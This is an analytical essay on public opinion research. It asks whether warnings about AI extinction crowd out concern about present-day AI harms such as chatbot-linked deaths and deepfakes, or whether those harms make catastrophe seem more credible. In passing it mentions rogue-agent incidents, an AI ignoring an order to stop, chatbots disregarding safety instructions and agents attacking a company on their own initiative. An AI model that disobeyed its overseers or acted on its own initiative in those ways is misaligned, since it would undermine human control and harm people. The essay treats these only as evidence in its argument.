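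The average would also hardly move if two groups of about equal size reacted in opposite ways. Some readers may have decided that bias is a side issue, while others decided that a company careless about extinction is probably careless about bias too.

Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The intervals support her more cautious wording.

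Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, publicly said in response to the article that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. The LessWrong commentary quotes him as adding that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so these experiments were not what changed it. He also distinguished individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, but he thought the feared distraction hadn't happened there either.

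### Worry, petitions and rankings

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate than existential risks, but none of the three ratings they report measures worry. Participants rated immediate risks higher on capability and likelihood, and rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. According to the LessWrong commentary, it is unsurprising that people find extinction less likely, since some immediate harms are already happening. People may still worry more about extinction.

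The equal impact ratings are odd, because the voters whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed judged existential risks much more damaging than other kinds. Perhaps Hoes and Gilardi's participants were reluctant to call the loss of many jobs anything less than highly significant, which left little room on a scale that stops at 10 to show that extinction would be worse. If so, the impact ratings are poorly suited to detecting whether extinction makes other harms seem small.

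Other parts of the questionnaires might have detected a change in priorities or behaviour. In February and May, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank outcomes by impact, included the petition for responsible AI development, and asked how important other societal issues were. In May they also asked participants to rank outcomes by likelihood and added questions on AI policy. They dropped all of these measures in June to concentrate on capability, likelihood and impact. The text of the article lists the measures but gives no results for the petitions or the rankings, so its conclusion about distraction concerns ratings only.

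Rankings matter because they force a choice, as the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues did. If existential headlines had pushed bias down participants' rankings without lowering its rating, that would also have been a form of distraction, and closer to how a voter chooses between candidates. The petition is harder to interpret because someone worried about deepfakes and someone worried about extinction could both sign a call for responsible AI. An increase in signatures would show that the headlines had moved people to act, but not which harms they were worried about.

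### A few minutes of reading in early 2024

Participants read five headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards. This resembles glancing at a news site reasonably well, but the distraction hypothesis is usually about years of coverage by many outlets. Readers who see stories about extinction every week and stories about wrongful arrests only occasionally may come to regard the arrests as unimportant, even though no single headline has that effect. They may also pay less attention to the arrests without thinking them less serious, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. Ratings collected right after reading headlines would not measure that loss of attention.

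The control group read nothing, which is a sensible baseline for measuring what existential headlines add. But a newspaper that leaves out a story about extinction will usually run another story in its place. If that story is about an immediate harm, such as biased hiring software, the relevant comparison is between the group that read existential headlines and the group that read headlines about immediate harms. Every experiment included both groups, though the coefficients in the article's text don't directly compare them.

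The choice of control group also complicates the evidence of amplification. Participants who read five alarming stories about AI had just spent some minutes thinking about AI as a danger, and the control group had not. The small rises in concern about immediate risks may reflect general alarm about AI and have little to do with extinction.

Having ChatGPT rewrite the headlines made the groups more comparable but the headlines less realistic. Real tabloid coverage of extinction is more lurid than the *New York Times*, and real coverage of present-day harm often includes a named victim, a photograph and a grieving family. The article describes the immediate-risk headlines as being about general problems such as bias and misinformation. This difference may matter a good deal, because *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that stories of AI risk raised concern more when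 they had identifiable victims than when they gave statistics.

Prolific's members are paid volunteers who answer surveys often, and balancing them for gender and ideology doesn't make them typical in other respects, such as how much they use AI. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but people outside Prolific might react differently.

The fieldwork is also more than two years old, and the public has since become more familiar with the idea of an AI catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of the subject, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many name AI. The share rose from 24% in its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* to 34% in its later *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The later post attributes the increase, as a personal guess,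 to faster progress in AI and the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026. Warnings may now tell readers less that is new, and so change fewer minds. But they may also seem less like science fiction, and a danger people believe in could compete more with bias and deepfakes for their concern than one they half dismiss. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Longer warnings

Other studies exposed people to longer or more persuasive warnings but measured only concern about catastrophe. They can show how much such warnings change that concern, and therefore how mild Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were.

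Some of the largest shifts come from studies by advocates. *AI x risk in the news*, a test of media items for the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale after people saw an item from *The Economist*. That is about eight times the 0.31 points that Hoes and Gilardi found on their ten-point scale, although the scales measure different things. *Paper summary* describes an earlier before-and-after study of articles and videos with American and Dutch participants, which also gave everyone the same treatment. In a pilot by Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

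A full article from a trusted magazine may well be more persuasive than five headlines. But people who answer the same question immediately before and after reading a frightening article can easily guess what result the researchers want, and some will answer accordingly. Wilson's design is even weaker because he relied on people's own reports of how much they had changed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 2.5-point change was due to the article in *The Economist*.

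Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong goals, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The comparison group read a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Because this group also read about AI, the design removes the problem with Hoes and Gilardi's control group.

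Field asked the experts to rate nine statements before and after reading. Before reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. None of the statements was about a present-day harm, so the survey can't test for distraction. It was also small, with about 28 readers per text, and only a tenth of the people Field approached replied. A larger version with added questions about bias and deployed systems would test the hypothesis on researchers, the people Crawford and Calo had in mind.

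The Kestin and Soares survey at Harvard in March 2026 tested a far longer exposure. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by an average of six percentage points, but the change varied widely depending on how much they had already heard about the subject.

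| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity was not significantly correlated with people's estimates before the event, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers changed their estimates more. They may have heard more that was new to them. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the effect of any warning depends on how familiar the audience already is with the subject, and results from 2024, when the public was relatively unfamiliar with it, may not apply to a later public. The expert group is too small to interpret, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

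The survey had no control group, so the talk may not account for all of the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after hearing an hour of arguments for them, even in an anonymous poll. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who skipped the second may have been less convinced. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The survey suggests that a long, two-sided discussion can shift newcomers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but whether it would also change how they see present-day harms is unknown.

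### What present-day harms do to concern about catastrophe

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked for research on whether present-day harms affect concern about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi had collected data on it. One of their groups read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones, so comparing its ratings with the control group's would show whether the headlines crowded out or amplified concern about catastrophe. The article charts this group's June ratings, but its text gives no coefficient or p-value for the comparison. The data and code are public on the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers can make the comparison themselves.

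According to the LessWrong commentary, headlines about existential risk raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as headlines about immediate risks did. If that reading of the chart is right, the immediate-risk headlines were a weak treatment, perhaps because participants already knew about bias and job losses and rated them as serious risks. Headlines that barely change people's views on bias are unlikely to change their views on extinction, so a null result would be little evidence about the effect of a report that shocks its readers.

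Precision would also be a problem. The June estimate for existential risk was 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, with a raw p-value of 0.04, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. If the reverse comparison is about as precise, it would miss a true effect of 0.3 points about half the time.

In a newer experiment, run in April 2026, Zhang (2026) had 635 Chinese adults read about either visible or invisible AI risks, attributed to one of six sources such as scientists, governments or AI companies. The data description, published as *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists trust in AI and fear of AI among the measures. A general measure of fear can't separate worry about fraud from worry about extinction, so the experiment doesn't show whether visible harms amplify or crowd out concern about catastrophe.

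## The case that present-day harms crowd out concern about catastrophe

A chatbot-linked death has a victim, a date and often a lawsuit, whereas an AI catastrophe hasn't happened and may never. The visible danger may well take most of the attention people give to AI, and it might also make them worry less about catastrophe. But there seems to be no published experiment in which news of present-day AI harms lowered concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that could have shown this effect, but their article doesn't report an estimate of the effect. The case for crowding out therefore rests on the psychology of worry, research on news coverage, and what happened to concern about climate change when COVID-19 arrived.

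### Learning about a danger by living with it

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) tried to explain why global warming didn't frighten people more. She argued that people come to feel at risk either by experiencing bad outcomes or by reading descriptions of them, such as experts' statistics, and that experience has much more effect.

In two experiments, Weber and two colleagues had people choose between a deck of cards that always paid $9 and a deck that paid $10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Both decks pay $9 on average. Of the people who saw the odds on a pie chart, 72% chose the safe deck, compared with 24% of those who learned the odds by drawing cards. Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, and a rare loss usually hasn't happened recently.

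Many people now have years of experience with AI, none of it catastrophic. Like the card players, they may have learned to disregard the rare loss. Many have also come across a scam or deepfake. Weber adds that people give a rare event too much weight when it has just happened, so a chatbot-linked death in the news could make chatbots seem more dangerous than the statistics justify.

This would explain why people worry more about present-day harms than about catastrophe, but crowding out also requires that the first worry reduce the second.

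### A finite pool of worry

The idea that worries displace one another is older than the debate about AI. Weber, citing a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer, wrote that as worry about one risk grows, concern about other risks falls, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She warned climate campaigners that frightening people about global warming might make them care less about other dangers. She noted that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans became more concerned about terrorism and seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties.

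Her experimental evidence comes from Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. They asked 14 farmers from the Argentine Pampas to choose crops for twelve plots, then gave them a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that brings dry springs to the region, and had them choose again. The land, prices and politics stayed the same. The farmers rated four worries from 0 to 10 each time. The last row adds up the four averages.

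| Worry about | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Worry about politics fell by half a point as worry about the climate rose, as the hypothesis predicts. But the fall was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and no comparison group repeated the exercise without a forecast. Worry about input prices rose by 1.8 points, a result that Weber's 2006 summary omits, and total worry rose too. If the farmers had a fixed limit on how much they could worry and had already reached it, the total could not have risen. A defender could reply that they had not yet reached the limit, but then worry about politics did not need to fall, and the hypothesis would need a way to determine when a person has reached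 it.

Weber also reports that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 without the forecast and −0.47 with it. With only 14 farmers, neither correlation is quite significant at the 5% level. Both also come from comparing different farmers, so they don't show what happens when one farmer's worry about a risk goes up.

The farmers' answers fit amplification as well as they fit crowding out. News of a dry spring apparently made farmers worry more about input prices, perhaps because a farmer who expects a poor harvest has more reason to care about what fertiliser costs. The question for AI is whether a report of a chatbot-linked death reduces worry about extinction, as the forecast did for politics, or increases it, as the forecast did for input prices.

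### Doing one thing and then stopping

Crowding out could also happen after people act. Weber coined the term "single-action bias" for the tendency to take one step against a worrying risk and then stop, even if further steps would help. She thinks the first step relieves the worry that would have prompted the others. In her research on American farmers in the early 1990s, those concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed or priced their crops, or to lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these three things. She also cites radiologists who stop examining an X-ray after finding one abnormality and so miss others, though this may have more to do with how people search than with worry.

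Suppose a legislature requires companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, to recognise suicidal users and direct them to help. A parent who had followed the news about chatbot-linked deaths might feel that the government had dealt with AI, and stop following the subject. The law would not help keep more capable systems under human control, but it might relieve the worry that would have led her to support a law that did, even if she thought catastrophe as likely as before.

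The evidence for the bias is mixed. Hansen and colleagues found no sign of it in their crop exercise, where farmers who planned to give more attention to one kind of decision didn't plan to give less to others. They suggest that a hypothetical step may not relieve worry as a real one does. When they looked at what the farmers actually did, they found that those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have bought crop insurance (−0.47). But only 8% of the farmers irrigated, so the first correlation depends on very few people. And farmers who can store grain until prices recover may need insurance less.

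Applying the bias to AI laws also extends it further than Weber did. The farmers and radiologists had acted themselves, while most people would only read about a chatbot law, though those who had campaigned for it are a closer match. Researchers could test the wider claim by telling half of a sample that such a law had passed, then asking everyone whether they supported safety tests for advanced AI. Lower support among those told about the law would suggest that it had relieved their worry. The law might also raise support by persuading people that governments can regulate AI.

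### Competition for a place in the news

The argument about news does not depend on how much people can worry. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that public issues compete in a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. A US network newscast of the time ran about 22 minutes and covered 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had space for about eight. Zhu argued that more outlets would not remove the limit, because audiences have limited time and can attend to only a few things at once. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

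He turned this into a model of how the share of people who consider an issue the country's most important problem changes from week to week. With two issues, it is:

change in *P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

*P* is the share of people most concerned about the first issue, and *Q* is the share most concerned about its rival. *M* and *N* are the amounts of news about the first issue and the rival, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly each kind of coverage attracts people. The values of *P*, *Q*, *M* and *N* come from the week before. The first term is the share of people who switch from the rival issue because of coverage of the first, and the second is the share who switch to the rival because of coverage of it.

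If the first issue in the model is AI catastrophe and its rival is present-day AI harms, catastrophe has few supporters to lose when few people rank it first. Suppose a wave of stories about chatbot-linked deaths draws away a tenth of the people who consider catastrophe the most important problem. The loss would be two percentage points if 20% of the public had held that view, but a tenth of a point if only 1% had. With so few supporters to lose, catastrophe would be hurt more by losing news coverage to present-day harms, because *M* would fall and the issue would attract fewer new people.

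Zhu tested his model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He compared polls with counts of stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three television networks. Coverage of the deficit drew people away from concern about the war, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. Coverage of the war drew people away from concern about the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the American-led coalition prepared to fight. However, coverage of both the deficit and the war increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters' frequent speculation about the economic damage.

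Competition was therefore common but not universal. The test was likely to find it because the polls let people name only one problem as the country's most important. Zhu also had only 16 polls and used them to estimate values for the missing weeks. He acknowledged that patterns in national totals may not hold for individuals.

*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) points the same way over a much longer period. It analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly competed with each other, and that this balance did not change over the six decades. Issues involving materialistic values (roughly, economic and physical security) were more likely to compete than those involving other values. Fraud, job loss and extinction all threaten security, so one might expect them to compete as well. However, Gallup's question also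 forces respondents to choose between issues.

### AI as an ordinary consumer product

Present-day harms might also change what kind of danger people think AI is. In the psychological research Weber reviews, hazards differ along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, such as nuclear reactor accidents. The other is how new and poorly understood a hazard seems. Weber thought people who pictured climate change as gradual warming would have little reason to dread it, because it would seem familiar and controllable to them. They could, for example, move from Miami to Vancouver.

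Chatbot-linked deaths could make AI seem familiar and controllable in the same way. A bereaved family sues a company over a faulty product, and the company promises improvements. When Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI, the company responded in part that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT, much as a carmaker might say it had fixed the brakes on later models. A reader who has seen many such cases may come to think of AI as she thinks of cars and medicines, which injure some people but are kept reasonably safe by regulators and courts. She might be angry with OpenAI and still find the idea that such a product could end humanity absurd.

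Weber reports that familiarity tends to make hazards seem less risky, and gives this as one reason technical experts fear nuclear power less than the public does. The pattern is less clear for AI, since some of the people most familiar with the technology signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Climate change shows how one danger can come to dominate a wider subject. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) covers three decades in which American news about the environment focused increasingly on climate change. Over that period, people's general concern about the environment became more closely tied to their views on climate change than to their views on any other environmental problem. Similarly, "AI risk" could come to mean dangerous chatbots and deepfakes. A poll measuring only general concern about AI would not reveal the change.

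Even then, people may not become less worried about catastrophe. Egan and colleagues estimate that Americans are more concerned about the environment than they would be if climate change were less dominant, though also more divided by party. So concern about a subject as a whole can rise while one danger dominates it. But the estimate doesn't show what happened to worry about water pollution or endangered species, which are closer to the position catastrophe would be in.

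### Did COVID-19 displace concern about climate change?

The pandemic was an unusually good test of the finite pool of worry hypothesis because it was sudden, frightening and hard to ignore, and researchers had already surveyed people about climate change before it began. If a visible emergency displaces worry about a slower danger, climate worry should have fallen in 2020.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, perceived seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, a tiny change of 0.09 standard deviations. On four of five questions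 about whether climate change is real and caused by humans, respondents became slightly more convinced, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Respondents were also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future, and could answer "neither" or "don't know". For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% climate change. Even during lockdown, then, respondents chose the visible danger only about as often as climate change for the UK, and less often for the world.

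Australia's wildfires and large climate protests also took place between the two surveys, and could have hidden a displacement effect by raising concern as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely because few respondents had a personal connection with the protests (only 3% had joined the youth climate strikes or had family who did), while the pandemic affected everyone. They also found no significant correlation between having heard of such events and changes in how serious people thought climate change was. Another difficulty is that the hypothesis is about emotional worry, while their questions were about seriousness and belief.

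Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic but worry about it did not. They studied the United States, Italy and China, comparing people's self-reported attention and worry with activity on Twitter and in the news. An early version, presented in Sisco (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Worry about climate change was even positively related to worry about COVID-19. Some people saw the pandemic and climate change as connected, but this didn't fully explain the relationship.

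Attention to climate also fell sharply in Britain. According to Evensen and colleagues, the share of tweets from identifiable UK locations containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% from March to August. Added tweets containing "covid" explain little of that drop. They made up about 1.5% of the later total, and adding that many to an otherwise unchanged stream would have reduced the climate share only to about 0.143%. Many tweets about the pandemic probably didn't use the word "covid", but people still seem to have posted about other things instead of the climate.

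Research on tweets alone can give a different impression. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that between 2019 and 2021 people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, both from day to day and from year to year. Climate tweets in worse periods also contained less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. Tweets mainly measure attention, though the announcement's title treats them as a measure of concern. The calmer tone could mean that people had become less worried, but it could also mean that the angriest people had switched to posting about the pandemic. In that case, the average climate tweet would become calmer even if nobody's worry changed.

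Other emergencies may have had a stronger effect. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of stress among young people, says the evidence for a finite pool of worry is mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues also cite research finding that economic trouble during the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change and led people to doubt that it was real or serious.

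The pandemic surveys are good evidence that a new danger can take attention from an old one without making people worry less about it. They also count against the view that a few news reports about chatbots would reduce worry about extinction, since a pandemic that kept people at home for months barely changed how serious they thought climate change was.

### How far the comparison with AI carries

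Evensen and colleagues suggest why the recession and the pandemic may have had different effects. In the decade between them, climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, and attitudes tend to stabilize as people grow familiar with a subject. If that is right, the pandemic results may not apply to AI catastrophe. Many people first heard about it as a serious possibility only in 2023, and their views may be as easy to change as views on climate change were in 2008. This is probably the best reason to think present-day harms could still reduce worry about catastrophe, although the two crises also differed in many other ways.

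Present-day AI harms and AI catastrophe are more closely related than COVID-19 and climate change, which could weaken the competition between them or reverse it. People learned little from COVID-19 about whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. A deepfake and a loss of human control would both involve AI, perhaps from the same company, so news about the first may change what people think about the second. Zhu mentions research on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

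However, *Credible Threat*, a study of how people perceive global risks, found that people saw the pandemic and climate change as similar in many ways. That similarity may have helped protect concern about climate change, just as the similarity between present-day AI harms and AI catastrophe might protect concern about catastrophe.

Present-day harms and catastrophic risks could compete even more for attention because both involve AI. An editor who wants one AI story for tomorrow's paper has to choose between a lawsuit over a death and a warning about extinction, and only the lawsuit has new facts. If the two stories were about different subjects, the editor would not have to choose between them.

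How reporters tell the story may therefore matter as much as which story they choose. Concern about the recession grew when reporters covering the war and the deficit also speculated about the economy. Similarly, coverage of a chatbot-linked death might increase concern about catastrophe if reporters also ask whether companies could control a far more capable system. Coverage of only the faulty product and the lawsuit would give readers no such reason to think about catastrophe.

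## The case that present-day harms make catastrophe easier to believe

Some readers may connect a chatbot-linked death with catastrophe even if the reporter doesn't. An AI system that harms people may sound to them like the plot of a film until they hear of a real case. After that, a system that harms far more people may seem less far-fetched.

Present-day harms could increase concern about AI catastrophe for psychological or logical reasons. Psychologically, a vivid case makes danger from AI easier to imagine. Logically, some present-day harms are evidence that catastrophe is more likely, so a careful reader should worry more. One reason can apply without the other. For example, an interview with a grieving parent may frighten people without providing any evidence about future systems, while a technical report of an AI system that ignored an order to stop may be good evidence even if it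 frightens nobody.

### Vivid cases

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues think it explains part of the public's reaction to chatbot-linked suicides, because a widely remembered case makes such deaths seem more common than they may be.

However, people can remember a suicide but not an AI catastrophe. The availability heuristic can connect the two only if people ask themselves a vaguer question, such as whether AI is dangerous, and let the answer influence their estimate of extinction. Anyone who thinks about extinction specifically will mostly recall films. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films like *The Terminator* lead audiences to group AI takeovers with superhero villains.

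Vivid cases may also reduce psychological distance, which is how remote something feels in time, place and the kind of people it affects, and how hypothetical it seems. Extinction caused by a machine nobody has built is distant in most of these ways, but a chatbot-related death last month in an ordinary family is not. If readers think of both as "AI harming people", the death may make extinction feel closer. Otherwise, only the danger from chatbots will feel closer, and extinction may seem even more like science fiction by comparison.

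### Accidents as signals

Some accidents alarm people far more than the direct damage would suggest, because people read them as evidence of worse to come. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote about these signal events in *Science* in 1987. *The Social Amplification of Risk*, by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues including Slovic (1988), made the idea part of a broader theory. In its example, a train wreck may kill many people but cause little public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great alarm if people conclude that the experts don't understand the technology or can't control it, since more and possibly worse accidents would then be likely.

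They give several examples of what people may conclude from an event:

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Regulators or executives resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute whether a study is valid | The experts don't understand the hazard |
| Regulators say that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with others | The managers don't care about the people it will harm |

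OpenAI's remark that Bowen Wan's case involved an older version of ChatGPT may reassure people who see chatbots as ordinary products. But someone who thinks that nobody understands chatbots may take it as an admission that the company releases its systems before it knows what they do. The same death can therefore seem like an isolated accident to one reader and a warning of worse to another, depending on how well they think people understand AI.

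Kasperson and colleagues describe the consequences of an event as spreading like ripples in a pond, from the victims to a company, then to its industry and sometimes further. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers expected to profit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, whoever had made it. Kasperson and colleagues also suggest, without offering data, that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania may have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. If worry can spread that far, it could surely spread from a chatbot to a more powerful AI system. The cheese case doesn't show worry spreading to a much worse danger, because buyers feared the same illness from another producer.

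Kasperson and colleagues use "social amplification" to mean that the press, public agencies, campaigners and friends intensify or weaken a message about a risk as they pass it on. This could lead one concern to raise another, but they note that direct experience can reassure people, as it does with driving, and that repeated news stories draw attention to one problem and away from others. The theory is therefore compatible with present-day AI harms either amplifying or crowding out concern about catastrophe. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict how the public would respond to a new risk.

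### When a harm is evidence

Whether a present-day harm *should* raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on what caused the harm. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to direct suicidal users to a helpline, and it doesn't. Some people fear a catastrophe in which developers can't make far more capable systems follow instructions. If developers train those systems in much the same way as the chatbot, its failure is evidence about them. A sexual deepfake usually exists because the software did what its user asked, so it is little evidence that AI will escape human control. It is better evidence that people will misuse capable AI and that companies won't stop them, which matters for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

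Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such evidence should change an estimate. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that today's training methods are fundamentally unreliable. If they are, she thinks it 90% likely that she will hear this year of a chatbot ignoring a safety instruction. If they aren't, she thinks it 60% likely, because even good methods sometimes fail. When she hears of a case, her estimate that the methods are unreliable should rise to:

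(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with unreliable methods and 1% with reliable ones, her overall estimate rises from 2.8% to about 3.5%. News of a deepfake should leave her estimate at 2.8% if she thought the deepfake was equally likely whether or not the methods were reliable.

These figures are invented, but the increase has a limit whatever figures she uses. The probability of catastrophe given some event can't exceed the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of the event. This reader thought a case of this kind 66% likely, so hearing of one can't justify raising her estimate of catastrophe by more than about half. The tenth story about a disobedient chatbot should hardly change her estimate. An event she thought very unlikely, such as AI agents attacking a company on their own initiative, could justify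 a much larger increase.

Some harms should even lower a reader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who mostly hears of AI systems making stupid mistakes may reasonably conclude that AI capable of threatening humanity is further off than she had thought.

Researchers could test whether people reason this way by writing equally upsetting stories about a disobedient chatbot and a deepfake, then asking readers how likely humans are to lose control of AI. If only the chatbot story raises their estimates, they are probably thinking about causes. If both stories do, vividness or distrust of AI companies is a likelier explanation.

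### Harms that add up

Present-day harms may also be part of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord has this kind in mind when he says that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". An accumulative catastrophe happens when smaller harms, usually called ethical or social problems, gradually build up until they pass a critical threshold.

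*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how existing AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe. It uses Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which makes such a catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is war between great powers, because it could push countries to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

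Their own examples are about power and information. AI rivalry between the United States and China could discourage international cooperation and tempt developers to neglect safety. Technology companies may become too powerful for governments to regulate. In February 2021, when Australia proposed making Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments are also using AI to watch their own citizens.

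This argument doesn't require a superintelligent machine, so it may persuade people who dismiss extinction as science fiction. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present it as a hypothesis. They largely leave aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, so they don't claim to know whether AI has raised total existential risk. The size of the effect also depends on how large the risk was before AI made it worse. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century were 1 in 1,000 and AI-generated misinformation increased it by a tenth, AI would have added only 1 in 10,000.

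Not every present-day harm accumulates like this. Misinformation could plausibly weaken a country's response to a pandemic, but it is much harder to see how chatbot-linked deaths, however many, would threaten humanity's survival. The stories that upset readers most may therefore do little to support the accumulative argument. The argument also makes surveys harder to interpret, because someone who accepts it may start to count permanent mass surveillance as a catastrophe and report more concern about AI catastrophe, without thinking extinction any more likely.

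### Floods, heatwaves and climate change

Other hazards offer some evidence on whether people actually draw such conclusions. Climate change resembles AI in that its present-day harms, such as floods and bushfires, are also signs of a larger danger. If vivid harms make the larger danger easier to believe, people who have lived through extreme weather should worry more about the climate.

Present-day harms sometimes make catastrophe easier to believe. Ghasemi (2025), of UNSW Sydney, describes the research on climate change as mixed. Some of it suggests that experiencing extreme weather makes people more likely to believe in climate change, worry about it and vote for Green parties, but other studies found no effect on beliefs, concern or behaviour. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change Perceptions* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2021) also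 describes the evidence as limited and in some cases contradictory.

The effects researchers do find tend to be small. Pooled results from 17 papers with 82,952 participants indicate that a 1°C rise in temperature increases worry about climate change by 1.2%, or at most about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Longer spells of warmth had larger effects, and behaviour changed less than beliefs did.

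*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues) found that perception of climate change correlated significantly with experience of unusual temperatures and with general experience of hazards, but negligibly or not at all with experience of other events. The correlations were higher when researchers relied on people's own reports than when they studied actual victims. Perhaps the worry came first, and people who already worried about climate change were more likely to remember a hot week as a sign of it.

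Xia and colleagues suggest that experience often fails to change people's views because people adapt and because of how they explain events. A homeowner can blame a flood on the river or the local council. Similarly, a reader can blame a chatbot-linked death on the user's illness or on one careless company. The death gives the reader a logical reason to worry about more capable systems only if she blames something those systems would share.

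The comparison with floods is inexact. A chatbot's role in a death may be obvious from the transcript, but climate change's role in any one flood is hard to see because floods happened long before it. However, flood victims experience the harm themselves, while most people only read about chatbot-linked deaths. If being flooded often doesn't change people's views of climate change, a news story about a chatbot may not do much to change their views of the risk of extinction from AI.

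### Opinion after Three Mile Island

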